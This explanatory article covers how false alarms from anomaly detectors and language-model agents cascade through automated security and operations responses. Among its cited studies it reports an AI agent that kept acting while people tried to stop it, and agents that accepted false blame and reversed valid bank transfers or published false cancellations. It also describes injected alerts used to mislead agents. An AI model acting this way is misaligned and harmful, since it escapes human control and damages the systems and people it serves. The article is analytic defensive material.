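# How false alarms from AI anomaly detection cascade through automated response systems

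## What automated detection and response is, and how it can make things worse

In automated detection and response, software monitors a set of measurements, raises an alarm when they look wrong, and acts on the alarm before a person has checked it. Suppose a security system detects that many files on an important application server are being renamed at once. Ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them) produces that pattern, so the system disconnects the server from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the account the service runs under. But the renaming was part of a bulk migration that the company had approved, and the response has taken down a service that customers use.

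*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) constructs this scenario to work out who would be accountable for such a mistake. The paper describes its evaluation as analytic, with no measurements from a working security team. The scenario is useful because nothing in it is broken. The files really were being renamed and the system followed its rule, but it had no information that somebody had scheduled a migration.

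### The loop

Systems of this kind differ a lot in their hardware and purpose, but they all run through the same steps:

1. Measurement: sensors or logs supply data about the system.
2. Detector: some component turns the data into an alarm. "Detector" covers everything from a single cut-off value to a large language model.
3. Decision rule: a rule ties alarms to actions, for instance "isolate the machine if the ransomware score is above 0.9".
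4. Action: the system carries out whatever the rule prescribes.
5. Effect: the action changes the system, in the way its designers intended and often in other ways too.
6. New measurement: the changed system produces the next data, which go back to the detector.

Because of the last step, counting false alarms isn't enough to measure the harm they do. Once the system has acted, the detector is measuring something that the action has changed. In the migration case, the isolated server no longer answers requests, so any other monitor that checks for answers may raise its own alarm.

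Here is the loop in four fields:

- Computer security. The migration scenario is the example: file activity goes in, a ransomware alarm comes out, the server loses its connection, and the service behind it stops.
- Cloud services. A load balancer, which shares out incoming requests among many servers, sends each server a small test request every few seconds. This is a health check. A server that misses several in a row gets no more traffic. The remaining servers take over its share, so the next round of tests reaches busier machines.
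- Power grids. A protective relay at a power station measures voltage and frequency, and disconnects the generator if either stays outside a set band for too long. That protects the generator. It also leaves the grid with less supply, and the relays at other stations measure the difference.
- Emergency dispatch. Rooftop microphones pick up a bang, software classifies it as gunfire, and the dispatch system assigns the nearest patrol car. Officers arrive expecting a gunman, and the district has one car fewer for other calls. (Where a person listens to the recording and decides first, the response is no longer automated in the strict sense.)

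### The basic terms, and one test

A detector can raise an alarm when there is no hazard, which is called a false alarm or false positive, or it can miss a hazard that is present. Making the detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, and no setting eliminates both unless the data clearly distinguish hazards from normal conditions. When hazards are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate.

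An automated response is an action that a system takes because of an alarm, without a person deciding whether to act in that instance. The system follows a rule that people wrote earlier. Software that only proposes a step and waits for an analyst to approve it does not count.

A cascade is a chain in which one failure or response causes further failures or responses elsewhere. Amplification occurs when the total harm is greater with a response than it would have been without one. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. The migration scenario as described is amplification without a cascade, since one service goes down and the failure doesn't spread. A grid operator's automatic scheme that disconnects one district after another to keep the rest of the country supplied is a deliberate cascade, and if it works, it reduces the total harm.

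To judge any incident, we therefore compare the harm with the response to the harm that would have occurred without it. A false alarm normally leads to almost no harm if nothing responds to it, so nearly any damage from the response counts as amplification, and the main question is how much. True alarms are harder to judge. If the renaming had been real ransomware, the same isolation would have cut off service to the same customers, but it might still have prevented more harm than it caused. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the automated response. Any estimate has to include what people would have done at their own pace, because they would usually have noticed the problem eventually.

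### Four kinds of detector

Incident reports often mention "the monitoring system" without identifying its type. The type matters because different systems produce different outputs, and what a decision rule can do depends on the output it receives.

- A fixed threshold compares a measurement with a number that somebody chose in advance: more than 500 renamed files in a minute, or three missed health checks in a row. The output is yes or no.
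- A statistical test compares a measurement with the spread of past ones and outputs a score. A common score is z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the new value, μ the usual average and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values normally scatter. If a server averages 40 renames a minute with a standard deviation of 10, then 90 renames give z = 5. That is very unusual for the server. It isn't a probability that an attack is under way, although people often read such scores that way.
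- A trained model is a program whose parameters come from fitting it to examples. It can weigh hundreds of measurements together, and it outputs a label ("ransomware") or a score, often between 0 and 1. The score may look like a probability, but it only deserves that reading if someone has checked it against how often such alarms turn out to be true.
- A generative model, such as a large language model, takes in log lines, images or transcripts and outputs text. The text may be a verdict or an explanation, or it may be a plan with commands to run. When such a model also carries out the plan through software tools it is an agent, and then the detector, the decision rule and the action can all sit inside one component.

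Anomaly detection means flagging data that differ from a learned or assumed definition of normal behaviour. Most of it uses statistical tests and trained models, though a threshold is also a crude definition of normal. An approved migration is abnormal by almost any such definition, so it would probably set off all four kinds of detector if file activity were their only input. A language model might do better if it also had the ticket announcing the migration. The other detectors could use the same fact, but an engineer would have to add it as an input or an exception.

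### How much of the record involves AI

Many of the best-documented incidents involve fixed thresholds or health checks, with no trained model. Kang and colleagues write that fully unattended cyber defence "is not yet ordinary practice". They compare their migration scenario with a real event, the July 2024 outage in which a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. They note that this was not a case of automated containment after a false alarm. The outage supports the broader claim that security tools can take services down, but it is not evidence of how often AI detectors do so.

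Even so, people tend to suspect AI when automated systems fail, as they did during a series of outages in the United States and elsewhere between 11 and 17 November 2026. The explanations in this table come from *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (ABC News, 2026) and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

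| November 2026 | Organisation | What failed | Cause given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams, Copilot and other Microsoft 365 services | A latent defect in a network fix from the summer |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications; flights grounded nationwide | Work to replace copper wire with fibre flooded the network with data |
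| 16 | United Airlines | Applications for pilots; some departures late | A "technology issue" |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Transactions | A software bug |
| 17 | Apple | App Store, iCloud and other services | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance |

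The sources disagree about when the Microsoft outage began. Grantham-Philips and colleagues date it to 11 November. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) follows a Microsoft executive's account and dates it to about noon on 12 November. According to the executive, traffic had begun to rise about 15 hours before that, which may explain the earlier date.

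The grounding of flights drew the most speculation. Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, reports that many people found the timing suspicious because the FAA had begun to roll out an AI tool for routing air traffic days earlier. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy maintained that AI was not to blame. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then said on Fox News that "one guy in the tech industry", whom he did not name, thought AI was behind the outages. The man's idea was roughly a cascade in which a program that writes and repairs code changes one thing, and then everything else starts changing. None of the explanations in the table resembles this. Congressman Ted Lieu replied that the cause might be AI, ordinary bugs or old equipment, and that it would be good to have some facts first.

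On 18 November Mullin told a House committee he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries had not hacked the systems, according to Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*. That answered the question about hackers, which is a different question from the one he had raised on television. At the same hearing the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, testified that investigators had found no sign of malicious activity. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) repeated the government's position that day, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio added that there was no proof of a connection between the outages. The affected companies likewise reported no evidence of a link or an attack, and Microsoft added that its own outage did not stem from "AI / agents". (Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, according to an anonymous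 source of Grantham-Philips and colleagues, but that was a separate incident.)

Later accounts attribute the flight stoppage to routers and cable. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, found that two types of router were incompatible and that a switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, until messages flooded the system. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the instability reached 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. The head of the FAA told Congress on 1 December that the trouble came from installing a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

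AI plays an indirect part in outages. AI tools now find security flaws in old software very quickly, and organisations are rushing to patch them before attackers can use them. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, relays remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company now deploys fixes "instantaneously" where it used to test them more carefully. The best evidence of a link to a particular outage concerns the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems there did "not come back up" after patching that followed an October alert about PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find the PHP flaws.

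That is one of seven outages. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) applies the same explanation to all of them, which seems too strong. The FAA was replacing old cable. Microsoft's defect dated from July and was part of a fix whose purpose the company has not disclosed.

### Why incidents without AI still count

None of the seven organisations attributed its outage to a false alarm from an AI detector, and many of the older incidents in this field were not attributed to one either. These incidents are still good evidence about the later steps of the loop, because once an alarm reaches the decision rule, the consequences depend on the rule, the action and the state of the system. A command to take a server out of service has the same effect whether it came from a neural network or from a counter that had reached three.

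The evidence doesn't apply to the earlier steps. A record of failed health checks can't show how often a trained model will be wrong, whether a thousand copies of it will be wrong at the same time, or what an agent might do that isn't on a list of permitted actions.

Microsoft's outage is a good example of what does carry over. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's preliminary report. A July update to the gateway servers that carry Microsoft 365 traffic contained a defect that exhausted a server's processor and memory under heavy load. Load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where it was milder. Then Teams switched its traffic to the gateway that also carries email, when an unrelated fault had already taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service.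 Servers began to stop responding. Each time one did, the system sent its traffic to a working server, and the extra load triggered the defect there too. In less than two hours, the failure had spread to over four fifths of the gateway's servers. Servers that came back went down again under the backlog of traffic, and Microsoft said its automated recovery was not designed for so broad a failure. Engineers had to write a new update to undo the change.

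The servers really had stopped responding, so this was not a false alarm. Moving traffic away from a dead server is usually the right response. Here it probably amplified the harm, though the surge might have brought down many of the servers anyway. Rerouting would work the same way after a false alarm. If a faulty detector takes a healthy server out of service, the next server in line still gets its traffic.

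## Why most alarms about rare events are false

The share of alarms that are false depends as much on how rare the hazard is as on how good the detector is. Attacks on computers are so rare compared with harmless events that 99 out of 100 alarms from a detector with excellent test results can still be false.

### From measurements to an alarm

An anomaly detector learns what is normal, scores new data by how far they lie from normal, and compares the score with a threshold. In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) describe a login monitor they designed at the bank Wells Fargo that follows these steps. The system builds a baseline by recording, over a window of, say, 14 days, when each user logs in, from which device, to which application and with what result. It then scores each new login with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly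 splits the data at random. Ordinary logins have many near neighbours, so it takes many splits to separate one from the rest. A login that ends up alone after a few splits is unusual and scores high. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold, which is based on an alert budget, the number of alarms the analysts have time for.

Simpler detectors work the same way. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) describes two that engineers use on cloud software. One flags any value more than three standard deviations above the average. The other treats normal data as a single cluster with a centre and a radius, and flags whatever falls far outside it.

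Like a high z-score, a high value means only that something is unusual. Ghantasala and colleagues say that such a detector cannot tell an attack from an unusual but legitimate business process.

The server that averages 40 file renames a minute, with a standard deviation of 10, illustrates what moving the threshold does. Suppose the counts follow a bell curve, and a slow strain of ransomware raises the average to 80 with the same standard deviation. About 700 such servers together produce a million normal minutes in a day.

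| Alarm if renames per minute exceed | False alarms per million normal minutes | Share of ransomware minutes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22,750 | 98% |
| 70 | 1,350 | 84% |
| 80 | 32 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.3 | 16% |

Each step down the table removes most of the false alarms and misses more of the ransomware. (Real measurements usually have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true false-alarm counts would be higher.)

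Researchers often evaluate detectors with an ROC curve, which plots the share of hazards caught against the share of normal data flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is a popular summary. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen normal event, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC in the ransomware example is 0.998, which almost any researcher would be happy to report. Yet if ten of the million minutes are ransomware and the threshold is 70, the operator gets about eight true alarms and 1,350 false ones.

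### The arithmetic of rare events

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of hazards the detector catches, and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events it flags. Bayes' rule then gives

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all events that are hazards and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but set off an alarm.

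Suppose a company's systems log 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. The detector catches 99% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of harmless events. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are true (its precision). Catching all ten attacks would hardly change that, because the 1,000 false alarms would remain. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than it is, and for 90% to be true, it would have to fall to about 1 in 900,000.

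Analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert, according to a user study in *SherAgent* (2026). At that pace, 1,000 false alarms a day would take 170 to 330 hours to investigate, which partly explains why organisations want software to respond automatically.

Stefan Axelsson brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

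Axelsson then imagines a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then produces about one false alarm a day. If the detector catches both intrusions, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches 70% of intrusions, the figure is 58%. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect detection. When he compares published test results with these requirements, the anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates are at least ten times too high. Some detectors that match known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirements, though he doubts how well those results would carry over to real networks.

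He acknowledges that his base rate was an assumption, since nobody had good counts of attempted intrusions. The base rate also depends on what counts as an event. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) points out that the problem is worst for detectors that classify single packets of network traffic and milder for those that classify whole sessions. Grouping packets into sessions doesn't make attacks more common, but it gives the detector fewer chances a day to be wrong.

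### False alarms arrive together

The calculation so far gives every harmless event the same small chance of setting off an alarm. In practice, the chance varies a lot from hour to hour. A storm, a data migration, a surge in traffic or a failover (moving work from a failed machine to another) shifts many measurements at once away from the baseline the detector learned in quieter conditions.

With the threshold at 70 renames a minute, about 1 normal reading in 740 crosses it. If a busy afternoon raises the average to 60, 1 reading in 6 does, more than a hundred times as many, even with no attack. If a neighboring server fails and this one takes over all its work, the average rises to 80 and most readings cross the threshold. So the detector is least reliable when the machines are busy and have little spare capacity to absorb a mistake.

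*Fighting the Fog of War* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how alarms cluster at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In one incident, a flawed configuration change broke some storage accounts. The storage service raised an alert at 3:54 am, the databases that relied on it at 4:00, and the web applications that relied on the databases at 4:25. Engineers took nearly 50 minutes to realize they were all looking at the same problem. Five of Azure's basic services, including storage and networking, produced tens of thousands of alerts a day but only several hundred incidents in a year. More than 80% of alerts came within three hours of the start of the trouble. These alerts followed real faults, so they are evidence that alarms cluster but only weak evidence about false alarms. Alarms should cluster in the same way, though, when the common cause is a harmless surge.

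A daily average can therefore be misleading, because a responder that can cope with 1,000 false alarms spread over a day may get most of them in a single hour. There is also less reason to wait until two detectors agree, because the same storm can set off both.

### Drift and bad sensors

A baseline also goes out of date gradually. Staff change their hours, the company grows, and a software update makes a program write more files. If the server's average rises from 40 to 50 renames a minute over a year while the threshold stays at 70, false alarms become about 17 times as frequent.

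One remedy is to keep updating the baseline, but a patient attacker can then train the system to treat hostile activity as normal, as Axelsson noted. Ghantasala and colleagues therefore quarantine flagged events and exclude them from the update. If the new behaviour was legitimate, though, the alarms will presumably continue until somebody adds it to the baseline.

Operators often deal with a rule that raises too many false alarms by writing an exception to it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of repositories of detection rules, finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An exception can easily remain in place after the harmless program that prompted it is gone, and an attacker whose activity matches it will then go undetected.

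A faulty sensor causes a different kind of error, because the detector correctly scores a wrong number. A thermometer that slowly loses its calibration produces a trend in the data, and a detector that sees only that thermometer cannot distinguish this from a real rise in temperature. Attackers can imitate this drift. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) included gradual sensor drift among 12 simulated attacks on data from a sodium test loop at Argonne National Laboratory. The loop replicates part of a reactor's cooling system and has no nuclear core.

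Detection was rather poor in their 243 experiments with four methods. Average AUC ranged from 0.592 for the hardest type of attack to 0.739 for the easiest. Averages by method ranged from 0.580 for an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data, to 0.785 for a statistical method that looks for sudden changes. More severe versions of an attack were mostly no easier to detect. If the scores for normal and attack data followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.739 would mean that catching 90% of attacks required flagging about 65% of normal data. No operator could let a detector with that many false alarms trigger an automatic shutdown. These are laboratory results, and detection in a working plant might be better or worse.

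### Why published scores flatter detectors

For years, the usual way to score time-series detectors was point adjustment. If an anomaly lasts for 500 measurements and the detector flags any one of them, it gets credit for all 500. The rationale is that one alarm during a fault may be enough to react in time, but even random flags will probably hit some part of a long anomaly. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the adjustment raises the same detector's share of anomalies caught from 20% to 79%, and its F1 score, which combines that share with precision, from 0.32 to 0.85.

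In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) confirmed on synthetic data that random numbers can score an F1 of 0.89 under point adjustment. Lyu then tested the measures researchers have adopted since, counting how often a random detector scored within 10% of the best of six real detectors on 250 data series. With a single attempt, random detectors rarely came that close on any of the newer measures. With the best of 41 attempts, they came that close on 60% of the series for AUC, but on only about 8% for measures built on precision. A random detector's precision stays near the base rate no matter how many attempts it gets. These results matter in practice because machine learning researchers often run a model many times and report the best run.

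Unrealistic base rates are probably the larger problem. An ROC curve treats hazards and harmless events separately, so neither the curve nor the AUC changes when hazards become rarer. Precision does change, and test sets contain far more anomalies than real operations do. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* mentions one set in which 40% of the data were attacks. The detector from the worked example, which catches 99% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless events, would have these precisions:

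| Share of events that are hazards | Where that share comes from | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | The attack-heavy test set | 99.8% |
| 10% | Upper end of the typical shares in five common benchmarks (Lyu) | 99% |
| 0.34% | Typical series in the UCR Anomaly Archive, a stricter benchmark (Lyu) | 77% |
| 0.002% | The small office network (Axelsson) | 2% |
| 0.001% | The worked example | 1% |

Test sets can also have too little variety in their harmless traffic. In a large evaluation that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the late 1990s, the organisers used new attacks in the final test but did not vary the harmless background traffic in the same way. Axelsson suspected that this hid false alarms, because a detector that accepted only a very narrow range of traffic as normal was never tested on new harmless traffic.

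### Measurements from working systems

Field data support this arithmetic, at least for detectors that look at raw traffic. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examines a commercial security centre that monitors other organisations' networks. In 390 days, the fixed rules on two client networks raised about 30 million alerts and the centre reported 42 incidents, or roughly 700,000 alerts per incident. This ratio exaggerates the burden because the data include rules the centre had already silenced, one attack can set off many alerts, and the centre counts an incident only if some step of an attack succeeded. A small number of rules caused most of the noise. One looked for a label that programs written in Go attach to their web requests by default. Some malware carries this label, but so do harmless programs, and one harmless program can set off the rule with every request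 it makes.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) categorizes 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. These also came from fixed rules, which produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% were for failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The network rules could not have detected four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

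Whether the failed attacks count as false alarms depends on the planned response. An alert about a failed attack is false if it means "this server is compromised, isolate it", but true if it means "somebody at this address is attacking us, block the address". The centre has automatically blocked some such addresses since 2020.

Newer systems built on language models have much higher reported precision. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) evaluates an agent that investigates security incidents for Microsoft's customers and raises an alert when it finds an attack that other tools missed. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% to be true. For alerts about the first stage of an attack, when there is little evidence, the figure was 72.9%.

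This is consistent with the 0.01% because the agent only examines incidents that other software has already selected as important, so its base rate is far higher than that of raw network traffic. Customers also chose which alerts to grade, and those may not be typical. Still, 80% is a real result for the alerts people saw. Whether it is high enough to let software isolate a machine depends on how much harm the attack and the isolation would each do.

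*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both benchmark and field results for a system at Uber that watches employees' AI agents for signs of attack or leaked secrets. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, the system caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. In daily use, analysts judged 49% of its alerts false and 34% true. The other 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers.

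Part of the gap comes from how false positives are defined. Li, Hu and colleagues explain that many of the "false positives" in the field were cautious referrals of complicated but harmless sessions, such as work on large codebases, and that they never meant the benchmark to match real base rates. The perfect benchmark score also doesn't rule out frequent false alarms in practice, because zero false alarms in 260 harmless tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1%. At that rate, Uber's system, which handles more than 10,000 sessions a day, could raise over 100 false alarms daily.

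### Would better models solve this?

A more capable detector can avoid some errors by picking up differences in the data between attacks and normal activity that a weaker one misses. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a neural network that catches about 98.8% of attacks on a benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of about 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for an older method. By the paper's estimate, this cuts a security team's false alerts by 1,750 an hour, to 1,000. That is a large improvement, but the false-alarm rate is still 2,000 times what Axelsson asked for.

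Training doesn't change the base rate, which determines how low the false-alarm rate has to be. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* estimates that false-positive rates fell about tenfold in the nearly twenty years after Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data grew by more than that. A second model that checks the first one's alarms helps, but perhaps less than expected. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent kept 97.1% of the true alerts and rejected 73.4% of the false ones, about as good a rejection rate as human analysts achieve. If it did equally well on the 1,000 false and 10 true alarms of the worked example, about 266 false alarms would remain and precision would rise from 1% to 3.5%. To reach 50% precision, it would have to reject 99% of the false alarms.

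High precision is still possible. Uber also runs a simple filter, with no language model, that searches prompts for strings that look like passwords or access keys. It found 206 real credentials and raised six false alarms across hundreds of thousands of sessions, a precision of 97.2%. The false-alarm rate can be extremely low because access keys, unlike most attacks, often have a fixed format that little else shares.

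Some false alarms come from missing context, and a better model with the same inputs can't prevent them. Suppose a company runs five approved file migrations for every ransomware attack, and the file activity looks identical in all six cases. A detector that sees only file activity can't reach a precision above one in six. To do better, it needs another input, such as the migration ticket. Missing context probably also explains many of the benign triggers that make up half of the supercomputing centre's alerts.

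More evidence can greatly improve results. In an offline test on ten complex incidents, Freitas and Gharib compared two versions of their system with the same language model, GPT-5.4. Precision was 64% when the model judged each line of the incident's timeline separately, and 97% when it could form hypotheses and look for evidence for and against them across the timeline. This only works if the data contains the deciding fact, such as a record of the migration.

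## What changes when a generative model reads the signals

In security and operations centres, language models now condense a burst of alarms into a paragraph, name a probable cause and recommend a fix, and some also carry out the fix. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists several commercial products of this kind. Amazon and Microsoft offer agents for site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. Another product, Devin Oncall, responds to an alert first and calls in a human when it needs one.

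Microsoft's Security Copilot agent stops once it has raised an alert, but *SHIELDS* (2026) describes a system that also makes fixes itself. It works through the insecure settings on a computer, and for each one a "remedy agent" inspects the machine, proposes a fix, runs commands and rewrites files. By default it gets up to three attempts. A second agent rates the fix from 1 to 10 and lists its concerns. A third considers whether the change might interrupt a service, and recommends approving it, rolling it back or investigating further. The reviewers are language models too, so they may well share the remedy agent's blind spots.

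In an older responder, engineers decide beforehand which action belongs to which alarm. Here the model composes the action after the alarm has arrived.

### A verdict in words

Suppose a statistical test monitors the server during the file migration and outputs z = 5. An operator who gets too many false alarms can raise the threshold to 6. A language model with the same data might instead write that ransomware is encrypting the server through the backup service's account, and that the operator should disable the account and isolate the server. This text has no score to compare with a threshold, and it would probably read just as smoothly if the evidence were thin, because a model can write fluently about almost anything.

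Operators can ask the model for a confidence figure, but they need to check it against results, like any other score. They can also run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. This catches guesses, which tend to vary, but misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

The text is also specific, so it can be wrong in new ways. A mistaken explanation can lead to a sensible action against the wrong target, such as the backup account that a hundred other servers need, or to an action nobody had planned for.

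In one experiment, Clark and colleagues caused some disk reads to fail, then ran two agents, Stratus and Claude Code, three times each. Both agents blamed the application's error handling every time, and neither suggested checking the disk. A repair based on that diagnosis would have changed software that wasn't at fault. The agents in the study also tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they found, even if it was a brief disturbance that would have passed on its own. In several cases they had already found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were pursuing.

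Anyone who can write false entries into the logs can also mislead an agent that reads them.

### OWASP's entry on cascading failures

One agent's mistaken verdict can become the next agent's input. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, covers this problem under "Cascading Failures", the eighth entry in its Top 10 for agentic applications. It consulted more than 100 experts for the list. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, defines a cascading failure as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across connected agents, whose chained autonomous actions amplify the harm.

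The entry covers how a fault spreads, whatever its origin. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* lists possible origins, including a hallucination (a fluent statement that is false or unsupported), a corrupted tool and a forged message. Its warning signs include many agents repeating the same step and agents looping. SC Media adds spread from one customer's systems to another's.

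Sotiropoulos illustrates the entry with a false alarm. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an imminent coordinated attack, either because it hallucinates or because somebody has injected a false alert. The defence agents downstream treat the alert as authoritative and run their automated playbooks, response procedures that people wrote in advance. They shut systems down, isolate networks and cut off users.

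Sotiropoulos presents this scenario as an example of what could happen. OWASP used stronger language when it announced the list, writing that false signals had "cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact" and that the risks on the list were not theoretical. In the same passage, it named real cases for some other entries but none for this one. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP's 2026 review of the field catalogues published vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and breaches, whereas the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats. Most of the failures involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, so they are better evidence about attacks than about mistaken alarms.

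### Do errors grow along a chain?

The scenario only works if the later agents accept the alert. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), an earlier guide in the same project, introduced the term "cascading hallucinations", which suggests that errors get worse as they pass from model to model. But a second model might also notice the first one's mistake.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 chains of two or three language models on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first model answered a prompt, and each later model read the prompt and all earlier answers before writing a new one. Software then split every answer into single claims, compared them with reference facts, and had a language model judge them. It combined the results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

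In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-model chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Of the claims the researchers tracked between answers, later models corrected 35%, weakened 19%, made 7% worse, and deleted or wrongly "corrected" another 15%. The last answer in the three-model chains had fewer unsupported claims than the first but was slightly less accurate, with factual accuracy falling from 0.789 to 0.769.

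It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the chain itself. LLaMA-3-70B's average score matches the score for third position to six decimal places, which implies that LLaMA always went last in the main experiment, after GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V3. It may simply make fewer unsupported claims, whatever it reads first. A separate comparison of all six possible orders supports this. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, while chains that began with it finished at 0.304 and 0.326. Jamshidi and colleagues say that later rewriting increased hallucination in one of the chains that began with LLaMA.

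A simple model explains how a chain can improve a bad answer and spoil a good one. Suppose each agent corrects an inherited error with probability d, and adds an error to a correct account with probability e. If p is the chance that one agent's account is wrong, the chance for the next agent is

p′ = (1 − d) × p + e × (1 − p)

The first term covers old errors that survive, and the second covers new ones. The error rate stops changing when p = e/(e + d). Each handover multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − d − e, so the starting error rate affects only how long the chain takes to approach it.

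If d is 0.3, close to the 32% of claims that the second model corrected in the experiment, and we assume e is 0.05, the error rate settles near 14%.

| Handovers | Error rate if the first agent is wrong 40% of the time | Error rate if the first agent is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2% |
| 1 | 31% | 6% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 15% | 14% |

Whether more agents help therefore depends on how bad their input is. The chains in the experiment started with rather poor answers, so they had room to improve, and a raw stream of alarms that are 99% false has even more room. But if 98% of alarms are already right, each extra agent raises the error rate unless e is below about 0.6%. The OWASP scenario is the extreme case in which d = 0. No agent corrects an error, so the error rate climbs towards 100% as the chain gets longer.

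In the model, all errors are equally easy to correct, which is too optimistic. Agents that use the same language model and read the same logs will tend to miss the same errors, so d is probably lowest for errors that went uncorrected at an earlier handover.

### When each agent acts before handing over

In experiments with text, only the last answer counts, so an early mistake does no harm if a later model fixes it. Even a corrected mistake can do harm if each agent acts on its conclusion before passing it on. With four agents in a row, the same d and e, and a first agent that is wrong 2% of the time, the last agent is wrong in 11% of cases, but in 16% of cases at least one of the four is wrong and may have shut something down. If the first agent is wrong 40% of the time, these figures are 21% and 49%.

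A later agent can correct the diagnosis but may be unable to undo the actions already taken. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of AI agent failures, describes an agent that kept acting while people were trying to stop it. Each round of actions mobilized more people and equipment, and stopping the agent did not recall them. The next agent in a chain also inspects a system that the previous one has altered, so it may find a fault that wasn't there before.

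*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when they receive a false report that their correct work is wrong. The report is effectively a false alarm, and an agent that gives in to it makes the kind of error that e stands for. In one task, an agent that gives in returns a build system to an older version of Node, the software that runs its programs, and all later builds use that version. In another, the agent can reverse a valid bank transfer and send a replacement to an unverified account.

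A third task sets up a small cascade. Two calendar entries overlap for unrelated reasons, but somebody has altered the notes to present the overlap as proof that the agent double-booked an event. If the agent accepts the blame, it may delete a valid reminder and then, as a logical next step, publish a false cancellation.

### How well agents repair running systems
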